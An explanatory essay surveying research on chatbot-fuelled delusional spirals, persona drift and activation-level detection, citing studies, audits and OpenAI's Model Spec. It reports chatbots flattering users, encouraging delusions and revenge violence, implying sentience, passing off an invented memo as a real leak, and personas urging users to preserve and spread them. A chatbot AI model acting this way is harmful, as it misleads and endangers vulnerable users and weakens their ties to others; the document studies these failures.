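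The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The median conversation had 14 messages and the longest had 5,067. One user's log contains 31% of the messages, and two users' logs contain nearly half, so some totals mostly describe a couple of users. Where the team could identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o.

After reading samples of the logs, the researchers drew up 53 codes and later cut them to 28. A code is a label for something a message does, such as a user expressing romantic interest or a chatbot claiming to have feelings. The codes cover flattery and agreement, attachment, delusional content, talk of harming oneself or others, and the user's mental health. There were too many messages to label by hand, so the team used Google's Gemini 3 Flash. For each code, Gemini processed a message along with the three before it and scored how well the code fit the message, from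 0 to 10. The team counted the message as an example of that code if the score reached a cutoff, usually seven.

To check the results, the researchers labelled 560 messages themselves without seeing Gemini's answers. Gemini agreed with the majority of three human raters on 77.9% of them. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.566. A similar measure of agreement among the humans was 0.613, so Gemini did nearly as well as another person would have. But of the 280 checked messages that the team picked at random, Gemini applied the code to 49 and the human majority to only 25, so many of the paper's counts are probably too high.

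### From a screenplay to a love letter

Several of the paper's short summaries of participants' stories involve fiction. One user wrote screenplays with the chatbot at length and became attached to a recurring character. The user had the chatbot play this character, it wrote love letters, and the user developed romantic feelings for the chatbot.

Another user wrote stories about cosmology and developed a new form of mysticism from them. The chatbot played a prophet at the user's request and helped write mystical texts. Eventually the user identified the chatbot with one of the beings in those texts.

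A third user discussed science fiction with the chatbot and came to believe they were a character with supernatural powers and that others were watching them. This user told the chatbot, "I'm going to stop paying the corporation that keeps you enslaved". A fourth began by asking for career advice and later planned a wedding with one of the characters the chatbot was playing.

The screenwriter's path is the easiest to follow. Characters in a screenplay talk to each other, but a character played by a chatbot has only the user to talk to. Each step is small and sensible, since hearing a character speak is a good way to find her voice. The chat can therefore stop being work on a screenplay without anyone saying so.

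Bue never knew that Big sis Billie was fictional, but the screenwriter and the cosmologist had helped to invent the characters they came to believe in or love, and this evidently didn't protect them. Moore's impression from the transcripts, quoted in Stanford HAI's *AI's Delusional Spirals and What to Do About Them*, was that "People are really believing the AI." A fictionalist could instead say that the screenwriter and the cosmologist were still playing, only more intensely.

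The summaries are too short to show which message changed things, or whether the user or the chatbot started the change. Journalists had investigated several of the cases, which gives the summaries some outside support. Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues also interviewed nine people who said they had been through such episodes, for *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (2026). Many of Moore's participants took part in these interviews, and his team reports that the participants' accounts matched their logs.

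Some cases did not start with fiction, apparently including the gravest one in the sample. One user believed that AI was sentient and that OpenAI was committing genocide, wrote of having to kill its employees, and died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. The paper also quotes a reply to a man who believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend and who threatened to kill people there. Although he was not telling a story, the chatbot gave a reply that would have suited a revenge story, suggesting that he try to resurrect her first and then take revenge with her beside him.

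### Why the researchers struggled to tell play from belief

Moore's team went through many rounds of revision to get Gemini to distinguish role-play from sincere statements. The codes also treat role-play differently, which affects what the results mean.

| Code | Does role-play count? |
|---|---|
| User or chatbot expresses romantic interest | Yes |
| User or chatbot shows delusional thinking | No, unless sexual role-play includes a real delusion, such as that the chatbot is sentient |
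| User intends to harm others | No |
| Chatbot implies that it is sentient | The definition doesn't exclude it |
| Chatbot claims abilities it lacks | The definition doesn't exclude it, and one example is a line about physical contact from a sexual scene |

Two of the paper's examples show that a message's wording may reveal little about whether the user believes it. In one, which the researchers classify as fiction, a user tells a Dr Katie Key about a device he designed to give out more energy than goes in. In the other, which they classify as delusion, a user writes of having met a woman twice since her death, "her, actually her". Both claims are impossible, and both would fit in a story. The chatbot's previous message shows that the first is fiction, because it describes Dr Key recoiling, as a narrator would.

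Such clues are often missing. Gemini and the human raters saw only three earlier messages, so they wouldn't have known if a user had set up a story an hour before. Reading the whole log would help but wouldn't always settle the matter, because a user who started a game in the morning may no longer be playing by the evening.

For 13 of 20 messages, all three human raters agreed on whether the user was showing delusional thinking, and for 11 of 20 they agreed on whether the user took the chatbot to be sentient. They disagreed about a message in which the chatbot told a user that he could "blow up fake worlds for fun", but that a certain button would know when it was real. One rater and Gemini marked this as encouraging violence, and the other two raters did not.

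### Romance and claims of sentience

Across participants, an average of 21.2% of the chatbot's messages claimed or implied that it was sentient. The code covers statements such as "I love you" and "I wanted this to happen", so "I want you here with me tonight" would presumably count too, even if the chatbot said it in character. Gemini matched the human majority on 19 of the 20 messages used to check this code, so the figure is a fairly good measure of how often users read such lines, but it doesn't show how often they took them seriously.

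The paper reports that after a user's romantic message, the chatbot was 7.4 times likelier to express romantic interest within the next three messages and 3.9 times likelier to imply that it was sentient. A chart caption calls these figures odds ratios, and they can't be anything else. The chatbot's romantic messages make up 11.5% of all the messages in the logs. By the paper's own formula, the chance of finding at least one in any three messages is then at least

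1 − (1 − 0.115)³ ≈ 31%

Multiplying 31% by 7.4 gives far more than 100%, so the odds can have risen that much but the probability cannot. If a romantic reply started with a 50% chance, its odds would be 1 to 1. Raising those odds to 7.4 to 1 would make the chance 88%, which is a large increase but less than double.

Some of the link between romance and sentience also comes from the definitions, because "I love you" from the chatbot counts as both. If a user writes a love scene with the chatbot and knows throughout that it is fiction, the log will still contain a romantic message from the user, followed by a romantic reply that implies sentience.

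The finding that conversations run more than twice as long after romantic messages comes from comparing messages at the same relative point in their conversations. After messages in which the chatbot implied that it was sentient, conversations seem to run about 50% longer, though the paper's wording is ambiguous. Romance may keep people talking, but people may also set aside more time for a companion than for a question about a spreadsheet. The 7.4 figure is likewise only a correlation, since a romantic message is also a sign that the user has a romantic companion.

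The paper gives conflicting figures for some of its results.

| Result | Figures in the paper | Possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Users who expressed romantic interest | 19 of 19, or 15 of 19 | The lower figure counts only users with at least five such messages |
| Chatbot messages with flattery or agreement | Over 80%, or over 70% | Unclear |
| Chatbot encouraged violence after a user's violent message | 17%, or 33.3% | It discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases, so the 17% may be a mix-up |
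| Gemini's agreement with humans (kappa) on whether the chatbot claimed abilities it lacks | 0.08, or 0.25 | Unclear |

The team's online summary of the published paper gives the figures 15 of 19, over 70% and 33.3%. The figures on violence are based on 82 messages, and only two of the 19 users sent five or more of them.

### A mathematical model of agreement

Many of the delusions in the logs, such as new theories of physics, seem to have developed without any story. A common explanation is sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users and flatter them. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues asked whether sycophancy could mislead even a perfectly rational user, one who revises her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires.

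In their model, the user is unsure about a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion. If she thinks it 60% likely that vaccines are dangerous, there is a 60% chance that she says so.
2. The chatbot privately looks at two pieces of evidence. Each one favours the truth with a probability of 3/5 and the falsehood with a probability of 2/5.
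3. The chatbot tells her about one of them. An impartial chatbot chooses at random, but a sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, and may make it up.
4. The user updates her belief. In the basic version, she assumes that the chatbot is impartial.

Suppose she starts at 50% and voices a doubt about vaccines, and the chatbot tells her about a child's severe reaction. She would expect to hear such a report with a probability of 0.4 if vaccines are safe and 0.6 if they are dangerous. By Bayes' rule, the probability that vaccines are safe is now

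(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 40%

This makes her more likely to voice a doubt in the next round, which in turn makes a sycophantic chatbot more likely to give her another alarming report. Twelve such reports in a row would make her more than 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous.

The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy. When the chatbot was always sycophantic, half of the simulated users became at least 99% sure of the falsehood. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, users became that sure significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot.

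Forbidding the chatbot to invent evidence helps but doesn't solve the problem. If vaccines are safe, an impartial chatbot passes on an alarming report 40% of the time. A truthful but sycophantic chatbot whose user has just voiced a doubt can pass one on whenever at least one of its two pieces of evidence is alarming, which happens 1 − 0.6² = 64% of the time. Warning users about sycophancy also made these spirals rarer but didn't eliminate them.

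The model covers only agreement. It treats every message as a claim about the question, so it can't represent a user who thinks the chatbot is telling a story. Chandra and colleagues don't model this case, but a simple extension with invented figures suggests what might happen.

Suppose the user thinks each report is as likely to be fiction as fact, and that a fictional report would be alarming half the time whether or not vaccines are safe. An alarming report then has a probability of 0.45 if vaccines are safe and 0.55 if they are dangerous. One such report lowers her belief that vaccines are safe from 50% to 45%, instead of to 40%. Half-believing the reports only slows her change of mind, since 23 alarming reports in a row, instead of 12, would still make her 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous. If she were certain that it was all a story, she would stay at 50% however many reports she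 read. This assumes that she judges each message separately, but a real user might decide once that the whole conversation is a game.

### An audit with a simulated user

For *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues tested how ChatGPT behaves over 20 exchanges with a suggestible user. Another language model, Kimi K2, played the user and opened with one of 14 prompts, many of them about conspiracy theories or signs of mania. The team ran each prompt on GPT-4o and GPT-5, both on the ChatGPT website and through the API, the programming interface that most researchers use, for a total of 56 conversations. Two research assistants read every reply and rated the strength of each instance of harmful or protective behaviour from 1 to 3.

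| Average score | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, website | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, website |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All harmful behaviours | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| Encouraging delusions (one of the harmful behaviours) | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All protective behaviours | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |

GPT-5 did much better than GPT-4o. On the website, GPT-4o suggested seeking help most often around the fourth exchange and less often after that, while GPT-5 suggested it more often as the conversation went on. One grader noted that GPT-4o calmed the user at first but "started to escalate rapidly" after about the seventh exchange. Researchers can also study such changes in behaviour by measuring the model's internal activity.

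In one conversation, after a long discussion of vaccine conspiracies, GPT-4o offered to write a fictional whistleblower's memo "just as a thought experiment". It then said the memo read like "a real internal leak" and offered to add it to a case file for the user's mother. She would have received an invented document along with material the user took to be evidence.

GPT-5 had trouble recognising fiction too. In one conversation, the simulated user said they were calling a crisis line, then riding in an ambulance, then at the hospital, while apparently still chatting in real time, and GPT-5 accepted all of it. Kimi K2 had instructions never to break character, but also not to pretend to do things in real life, so the audit wasn't designed to show what a chatbot's words might lead a person to do.

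The audit has other limits. The two graders' scores for individual behaviours correlated only moderately, at 0.41, and the results may date quickly. In August 2025, GPT-5's API showed about ten times as much harmful as protective behaviour on the same prompts, but by October the protective behaviour was far more common.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models by having each write the next reply in 589 real conversation histories from 18 harmed users. Every model showed less delusional and sycophantic behaviour than the original chatbots had. But the researchers had picked conversations that went badly, and even GPT-4o did better when they ran it again, so the selection explains part of the newer models' advantage. When GPT-5.4 received more of the earlier conversation, its replies were more often delusional and less often discouraged violence.

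### Personas that ask users to save and spread them

Adele Lopez (2025) searched hundreds or perhaps thousands of Reddit accounts by hand. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* reports that from April 2025, many people, mostly users of GPT-4o, said their AI had "awakened". They posted manifestos on its behalf, started forums and campaigned for AI rights.

They also shared two kinds of text, which Lopez calls seeds and spores. A seed is a short prompt meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. A spore is a file that describes one persona in enough detail to restart it elsewhere. Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, and about half the time they produced the right sort of persona.

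When a persona asks to be saved or spread, the user can actually do it, by copying a description of the persona into a file and posting it on Reddit. The same is true when a persona asks the user to stay in the chat, but not when Big sis Billie asked for a visit.

The public posts Lopez collected are good evidence that people posted such texts, but much weaker evidence that the personas asked them to. She found few full transcripts, and a post that a user and a chatbot wrote together doesn't show whose idea it was. One commenter asked how much prompting had gone into the outputs. In one of the logs that Moore's team studied, it was the user, not the chatbot, who asked for a text that would preserve the chatbot's personality. The user pasted it into many conversations, and the chatbot then told the user that they had built a "symbolic consciousness scaffolding".

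In comments on the post, Lopez says she had recorded 115 cases and guesses that the total was between about 2,000 and tens of thousands. She searched where such people gather, so she couldn't estimate how common they are among chatbot users. She was surprised that using AI for romantic or sexual role-play didn't seem to make people more prone to this, whereas 15 of Moore's 19 users had expressed romantic interest several times. The two samples came from different sources, and Lopez says these relationships often became romantic later.

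Lopez calls a persona parasitic if it harms the user and also gets itself copied, though she accepts that one can doubt whether a persona is "trying" to do anything. *Persona Parasitology*, a later reply, asks what predictions follow from the comparison with parasites. A commenter on Lopez's post made a more basic objection: users who believe a sentient being is in trouble will naturally post on its behalf, so we need to explain why they believe it. Lopez replied that the users were motivated partly by altruism and partly by an inflated sense of their own importance, which the AI had encouraged. If the commenter is right, a persona doesn't need to be especially persuasive, because most people would respond to a plea to be kept alive if they believed it came from a sentient being.

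## Persona drift: what changes inside the model over a long conversation

The 19 users' logs contain only what the chatbots wrote. When a model's weights are public, researchers can also record its activations, the numbers it computes while writing each word, and follow them through a conversation. Much of this work is about persona drift, a measurable change in a model's character away from its starting persona. Researchers use the term for two nearly opposite findings.

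In some studies, a model loses a role someone assigned it. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) finds that models' fidelity to assigned personas declines steadily over long dialogues. A companion playing a medieval queen that drifted this way would gradually sound more like a customer service agent. In other studies, nobody assigns a role, and the model leaves the default assistant character its developer trained into it. Gemini's change into Xia looks like this from the outside, though nobody has published measurements of what happened inside the model.

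When a model starts to voice a character's wishes as its own, leaving the assistant character matters more than returning to it. If a model playing a queen slips back into its assistant voice, the user may be upset, but the model isn't urging him to travel. A model that has left the assistant character may write "I want you here with me tonight" to someone who never asked for a story. On companion apps the model starts in a role, so the important question is whether it can still answer as an assistant when the user takes the story for real.

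Readers can't always tell from the text of a chat which character is speaking. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, investigated an AI agent called Paul that began to refer to Paul as somebody else. The software had stopped resending the instructions that described Paul, although the earlier conversation was still in the model's input. When Fraile Navarro reproduced the fault, 37 of 40 sessions showed some failure of this kind, compared with none of the 20 in which the software sent the instructions again every time. Some agents seemed to recover after the user objected, but of 18 that did, only one answered as Paul when asked "who am I talking to right now?" The others identified themselves as Claude, the underlying model.

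Fraile Navarro therefore distinguishes a persona that is only represented in the conversation from one that the model enacts when it writes "I". A similar distinction would help with AI companions, because a transcript can be full of a character's lines while the assistant is still the one playing the character.

### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, released in January 2026, looked for a direction inside a model that shows how close it is to its default character. They studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and followed the same steps for each:

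1. They drew up 275 roles, such as consultant, ghost and jester, with five instructions for playing each one. They also wrote 240 questions that different characters would answer differently, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work. Combining these gave 1,200 answers per role.
2. Another model judged how fully each answer was in character, and the team discarded the failures.
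3. They averaged the activations over the words of the remaining answers, usually at a middle layer of the model. This average, a list of thousands of numbers, is the role's vector.
4. They did the same for answers the model gave as itself, which produced a vector for the default assistant.
5. They subtracted the average of the fully played roles from the assistant's vector. The difference is the Assistant Axis.

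If a is the assistant's vector and r₁ to rₙ are the role vectors, the axis is

v = a − (r₁ + … + rₙ) / n

To place a reply on the axis, the researchers average its activations to get h, then compute the dot product h · v by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. With v scaled to length 1, this is the projection of the reply onto the axis. A high value means the model is in a state similar to when it answers as the assistant.

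Subtracting any two averages gives some direction, so the team checked the axis against a principal component analysis, which finds the main way a set of vectors differ without anyone specifying that difference in advance. In all three models, the main difference ran from fantastical characters to consultants and reviewers, with the default assistant almost at the consultants' end. This direction was similar to the axis.

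Pushing the activations along the axis also changed what the models wrote. When told to act as a debugger, Qwen normally still gave its name as Qwen. When the researchers pushed its activations away from the assistant end, it called itself Alex Carter and claimed over a decade of experience in software. Stronger pushes often produced mystical or theatrical prose.

### Which conversations drift

To see how models move along the axis without such pushing, Lu and colleagues had other AI models play the users. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects, and repeated the experiment with three different models as the user. The model under test had no instructions about its character.

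The model's persona stayed close to the assistant in conversations about coding and writing, but moved much further away in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI and self-awareness. This happened with all three models tested and all three simulated users. A lonely user who tells an AI companion about his troubles and asks what it really feels combines the two subjects that produced the most drift.

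The data only partly support the idea that drift slowly gathers momentum, because the model mostly responded to what it had just read. The content of the user's latest message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Practical questions and requests for edits kept the model near the assistant end of the axis, while emotional disclosures and demands that it describe its inner experience moved it away.

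This may explain why Gavalas could restart the story so easily after Gemini interrupted it. A message addressed to Xia as his wife would be the sort that moves a model away from the assistant persona. However, the experiment used simulated users and models much smaller than the leading commercial systems.

A model can be far from the assistant end of the axis without being dangerous. The team asked Qwen to play one of the 275 roles and then gave it a harmful request. Replies further from the assistant end tended to be followed by more harmful answers, with a correlation between 0.39 and 0.52. But angels and demons were about equally far from the assistant, and the demons gave more harmful answers, so distance along the axis doesn't show what kind of character the model is playing.

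### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues then tried to keep models near the assistant while they were writing. Their method, activation capping, leaves the activations alone unless the projection falls below a threshold, τ. If it does, the method adds just enough of the axis to bring it back up:

h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

As a toy example in two dimensions, let v be (0.6, 0.8) and h be (1, 2), so the projection is 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2. If the threshold is 3, the projection is 0.8 too low. Adding 0.8 × v to h gives (1.48, 2.64), whose projection is exactly 3. Nothing changes at right angles to the axis, so in principle the model keeps whatever else it was representing. The term "capping" is slightly confusing, because the method sets a minimum. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026), which adapts the technique to stop models from gaming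 their tasks, calls this minimum a floor.

The researchers set the threshold near the assistant's typical value and applied it at eight layers of Qwen and sixteen of Llama. They tested it on 1,100 prompts designed to get harmful answers by giving the model a role, such as an extremist. Capping cut the rate of harmful responses by nearly 60% and did not reduce overall performance on four tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

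That 60% applies to deliberate attempts to misuse a model. For conversations that go wrong without such an attempt, the evidence is a few case studies in which the team replayed the same user messages with capping. In one, a simulated user became convinced that Qwen was awakening and mentioned that relatives were worried. Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality." With capping, it hedged and encouraged healthier behaviour. In another, Qwen promised to be the sole companion of a user who was cutting off everyone else. With capping, it suggested contact with other people.

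In a conversation that resembles Setzer's last exchange, a simulated user who had grown attached to Llama wrote of wanting to leave the world behind. Llama endorsed this and did not treat it as an emergency, while the capped model treated it as serious distress. The user's messages are fixed in a replay, though. A real person might have argued with the capped model, as Gavalas reportedly did when Gemini tried to stop, or gone to another app.

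The four tests also don't measure whether capping makes a model worse at playing characters, the drawback that matters most to a companion company. In a further case study, a capped Qwen still accepted the role of a broker of inside information but steered the user towards legal alternatives. That is encouraging, but a novelist might find that capping makes villains behave too responsibly. Capping also requires access to a model's internals, so only whoever runs the model can apply it.

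### Why assigned roles fade

The best-known explanation of drift comes from Li and colleagues, who in 2024 found significant drift within eight rounds of conversation. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) reports that Li and colleagues tested LLaMA-2-70B talking to itself. Their explanation involves attention, the weight a language model gives each earlier piece of text when it writes the next word. The description of a role usually comes at the very beginning, and its share of the attention shrinks as the conversation grows.

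If a model spread its attention evenly, a 300-word description would get 30% of it in a 1,000-word conversation but only 1% in a 30,000-word one. Real models don't spread their attention evenly, but the description's share still tends to shrink. Li and colleagues also proposed a remedy that guarantees the description a minimum share. A model's activations can also show a role weakening. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) reports that when models were instructed to play human users, an internal measure of the user role declined as the conversation went on.

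Attention decay explains why the queen starts to sound like a helpdesk better than it explains Xia. In the Assistant Axis experiments, the models that drifted had no character description in their prompts, because the assistant character came from their training. A fading instruction therefore can't be the cause of their drift. Attention may still play a part, because each emotional exchange adds text that makes the next one more likely.

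### Long sessions and shortened memories

Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CONTEXTECHO*, measured drift in much longer conversations. They collected 57 real working sessions, mostly programming, from people using AI coding agents. At various points they copied the conversation so far and asked the model an unrelated question in the copy, such as what its favourite programming language was, leaving the original session undisturbed. A judge model rated each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully like the assistant), and the team compared each answer with the one the tested model gave after meaningless filler of the same length.

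A model typically wrote that it had no preferences after filler, but after hours of real work it might choose Python. The team tested 23 models on one representative session, and 17 scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real work than after filler. All 23 were continuing a session that a Claude model had written, so some may have been copying that model's manner.

These wishes are small, but the models expressed them as their own, without being asked to play a character. Across all the sessions, answers to questions about identity stayed close to the assistant's usual ones. A model can therefore keep saying that it is an AI while expressing preferences it would normally disclaim. "I am an AI" is thus weak evidence that the model has stopped speaking for a character, and a user who gets that answer may reasonably keep believing the wishes are real.

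The drift often appeared early. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed it after one step of the session and Sonnet 4.6 by step 25, while Opus 4.1 did not clearly show it in the first 1,500 steps. An instruction whose influence faded slowly would not produce this pattern.

When a long session fills the space a model has for text, the software compacts it by replacing the earlier conversation with a summary. Over 169 compactions, the average gap changed by only 0.03 points, too little to count as a reset like the one Microsoft imposed when it made testers clear Bing's conversation after a few turns. Perhaps a summary preserves enough of a conversation's manner for the model to continue in it. Nobody has tested whether summaries of love stories behave like summaries of programming work, but if they do, a companion chatbot won't go back to being an assistant just because its earlier conversation has been summarized.

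The size of the effect depends heavily on the judge. Across all the sessions testing Claude Sonnet 5, the main judge found an average gap of 0.17 points, but another judge found a gap in the opposite direction. The ranking of models was more stable. In tests from September 2026, Claude Opus 5 drifted by 1.2 points, Fable 5.1 by about 0.2 and GPT-6 hardly at all, so long conversations don't inevitably cause this kind of drift.

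Ding and colleagues also pushed Qwen's activations back towards the assistant end of the Assistant Axis after the model had drifted. The projection recovered, but the answers did not, and their ratings fell slightly. The team pushed at a single layer, whereas Lu's group capped several at once, and claiming to like Python is a different failing from encouraging a delusion. Still, a position near the assistant end doesn't guarantee that a model is answering like the assistant.

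### Where conversations settle

Models may drift towards an attractor state, a pattern of behaviour that conversations repeatedly settle into, as well as away from their starting point. Ko and Geiping had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. When a model debated a copy of itself, the conversations began in much the same way for every model but ended in a region characteristic of that model. This also happened when the copies had no sides to defend.

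When different models debated each other, they usually influenced each other, and their final positions were on average 24% closer together than when each had debated itself. Claude Haiku moved least towards its partners, and GPT-4.1 nano moved most. Claude Haiku also commented on the conversation itself more than the other models did, and it drew its partners into doing the same.

Ko and Geiping measured the meaning and style of the finished text, not the models' activations, so their regions can't be placed on the Assistant Axis. Their conversations were also between copies of a model, with no human involved. But a user who answers every declaration of love with another may be playing the same role as the second copy. If so, companions with different descriptions could sound alike when the same model writes them, and changing the character might not change where the conversation goes.

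### When a corrective prompt works

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of keeping a model in an assigned role. In 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each, four models played students with ADHD telling a friend about their school day. The same four models rated the students' symptoms on a clinical scale from 0 to 54. Without any correction, the average symptom score fell from 27.5 to 7.6 by the end of the conversation.

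The team tried two general prompts, a short reminder to follow the role and a repeat of the complete description. They gave each one either on a fixed schedule or whenever the score had moved too far, which made four methods. In a fifth, one of the four models identified the symptoms that had faded and wrote an instruction about them.

| Corrective prompt | Timing | Reduction in the rate of decline | Final score |
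|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 7.6 |
| Short reminder | Fixed | 22% | 10.9 |
| Short reminder | When drift appears | 27% | 10.6 |
| Full description | Fixed | 35% | 13.2 |
| Full description | When drift appears | 38% | 12.9 |
| Specific instruction | When drift appears | 87% | 18.9 |

Waiting for drift before giving the prompt was not reliably better than giving it on a fixed schedule. The content of the prompt mattered much more, although the team tested the specific instructions with only one kind of timing. Gemini's reminders to Gavalas, which did not correct the claims about the truck and the agents, were like the general prompts.

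The experiment tested keeping a model in a role, so specific corrections may not work equally well for getting one out. Ding and colleagues tried to restore the assistant with a short exchange that reminded the model it was an AI without preferences and demonstrated a brief answer. Almost all the models then answered like the assistant again, and in a further test the effect lasted for at least 100 messages. The simulated students may have soon drifted again because their prompts disappeared after one reply, whereas this reminder stayed in the conversation. Unrelated exchanges of the same form also helped somewhat, so part of the benefit may come from any interruption.

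### Could activations tell performance from drift?

A model that writes a villain on request and a model that has drifted can produce identically worded threats. Davidson's example of the actor shows why more words won't settle which it is, since any further assurance could also be part of the performance. Activations are more promising evidence, because writing that a character is sincere doesn't by itself produce the activations of a model that has drifted.

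The Assistant Axis alone can't distinguish requested role-play from persona drift. Lu and colleagues calculated it from roles that models were playing on request, so a well-performed villain and a drifted assistant should both lie far from the assistant end. Requests to write in a particular voice also moved models away from that end. A company that treated every low reading as drift would interrupt a great deal of fiction. Probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations, can also misclassify fiction. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports that a standard probe for deception flagged many harmless pieces of fiction.

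Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) provide the best evidence that similar words can have different internal states behind them, in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They asked whether a model playing Darwin in 1882 represents Darwin's mistakes as true. They used a probe that scores the average false statement at 0 and the average true one at 1. Training Llama on a character's answers raised the score of the character's false beliefs by only 0.05, and telling a model whom to play also changed its internal representation of the truth very little.

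For comparison, researchers looked at emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. That training raised the truth-probe scores of false statements about historical atrocities by 0.28. So a model can say false things whether or not its internal representation of truth has shifted much. The 0.28 shift came from training that changed the model's weights, which a conversation doesn't do. Truth probes are also better suited to factual claims such as "I live in New York" than to wishes such as "I want you here".

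von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, checked whether probes still work during role-play. They gave three models characters such as a flat-earther and collected 8,916 answers. Some existing probes did worse than chance when true and false answers both followed the same character's instructions. A new probe scored 0.976 with Llama, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, so what the assistant would have said was still readable while the model was playing somebody else. All of this used single questions and assigned roles. von Klinski and colleagues leave natural drift in long conversations to future research, and they cite work showing that a model's internal representation of truth can itself shift a long way during a conversation.

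Other evidence suggests that performance and drift overlap. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, broke a small Gemma model's activations into separate features. Characters the model played kept a core of the assistant's features, but characters in stories it narrated did not. Both kinds of fiction switched on what Danilov and colleagues call Immersive Simulation Mode. This mode also sometimes came on when the model was answering as the assistant and the user expressed strong emotion. Gemma entered it at once, while a Llama model drifted into it over several turns. If this holds for larger models, detecting the mode won't be enough to tell whether anyone asked for a story.

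Nobody has yet compared requested fiction with natural drift while holding the words constant. An experiment could do so in four steps:

1. Collect long conversations with simulated users in which a model comes to express a character's wishes. In some the user has asked for a story, in some nobody has, and in some the user asked for one but later began to treat it as real.
2. Put the same reply, such as "I want you here with me tonight", at the end of every conversation and record the activations on those words. Do the same with replies the model writes itself, since reading a line may differ from producing it.
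3. Make a copy of each conversation and have the user write that he has packed a bag and his train leaves at nine. Record whether the model breaks character and tells him not to go.
4. Train a probe on the activations from step 2 to predict what the model does in step 3, and test it on new characters and new models.

Step 3 defines drift by what the model does when a real plan comes up during the story, so the researchers don't have to decide whether it wants anything. Without the third group of conversations in step 1, a probe could succeed just by detecting that the user had once typed "write me a story". *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) offers a further check. It describes probes trained on either instructed or spontaneous lies, then tested on the other kind. Researchers could do the same with requested and drifted wishes.

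The probe would also have to outperform a second model that only reads the transcript. If the second model predicted equally well whether the first would tell the user to stay at home, there would be little reason to look inside the first model.

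## Rules, notices and exit signals: ways to mark where the fiction ends

Even with a perfect probe, only the company would learn that its model had drifted. Someone would still have to tell the user in a way they notice, believe and understand in time. So far, developers have mostly relied on rules for what a model may say while playing a role, and legislators on notices that appear outside the role-play.

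### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave. Its rules have different levels of authority. Nobody can override a root-level rule, but developers who build apps on OpenAI's models can change many of the defaults, and so can users. The wording discussed here is from the October 2025 version, which OpenAI has since revised.

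OpenAI wants the assistant to go along with role-play and doesn't count fiction as lying. In one example, a user asks for invented government statistics for a satirical article, and OpenAI comments, "It's not lying if the user doesn't have a reasonable expectation of truth". This is close to Searle's view that fiction suspends the normal rules connecting words to the world. But a user's expectations can change during a conversation, so after a month of frame decay, the same line that didn't mislead him in the first week may mislead him badly.

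The model may continue the fiction after the user has stopped playing. When it is unclear whether a user has changed the subject, OpenAI wants the model to lean towards assuming that the earlier context still applies. For a story, this presumably means continuing until something suggests that the fiction has ended. This helps a novelist who returns after a break, but users who stop playing seldom say so. OpenAI also explains that when a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model, the software cuts it, giving priority to the newest and most relevant text. The message that set up the story is among the oldest, and if the software drops it, the remaining text may show a love affair without showing that anyone asked for one.

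Under one of OpenAI's root-level rules, the assistant "may not proactively escalate emotional closeness". In OpenAI's example of a bad reply, a user mentions feeling a little lonely tonight, and the assistant answers that it wishes it could be there to hold them, which is very close to "I want you here with me tonight". OpenAI rejects this as an unprompted remark, which leaves room for a character to say it to a user who has asked for a love scene.

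OpenAI also has a rule that when the user signs off, the assistant should simply say goodbye. Even asking whether there is anything else it can do counts as a mistake. All five of the farewells that kept people talking to Jessie would break this rule. It is only a default, so a developer could instruct a companion to behave differently, but another root-level rule would still forbid the companion from undermining the user's relationships with other people.

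Two further examples help show when to leave a role, although neither involves role-play. In the first, a user who hasn't slept for two nights feels close to universal truths and wants a flight to Iceland tomorrow. The approved reply suggests rest and a talk with a professional or someone the user trusts, instead of looking for flights. In the second, the assistant is watching by video when a user walks away from a pan on a lit stove. It should say nothing at first, and speak up when dark smoke starts to rise from the pan.

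The example of the smoking pan seems a good guide to when a model should break character. Interrupting every story that contains a street name would be as excessive as warning about every lit stove. But the assistant in the example can see the smoke, whereas a chatbot usually knows only what the user types. A user who goes out to do what a character asked may not mention it until he gets back.

An assistant can drop a role without ending the conversation. OpenAI tells the assistant never to change the subject or quit in conversations about mental health, whereas Gemini reportedly tried to end its conversation with Gavalas.

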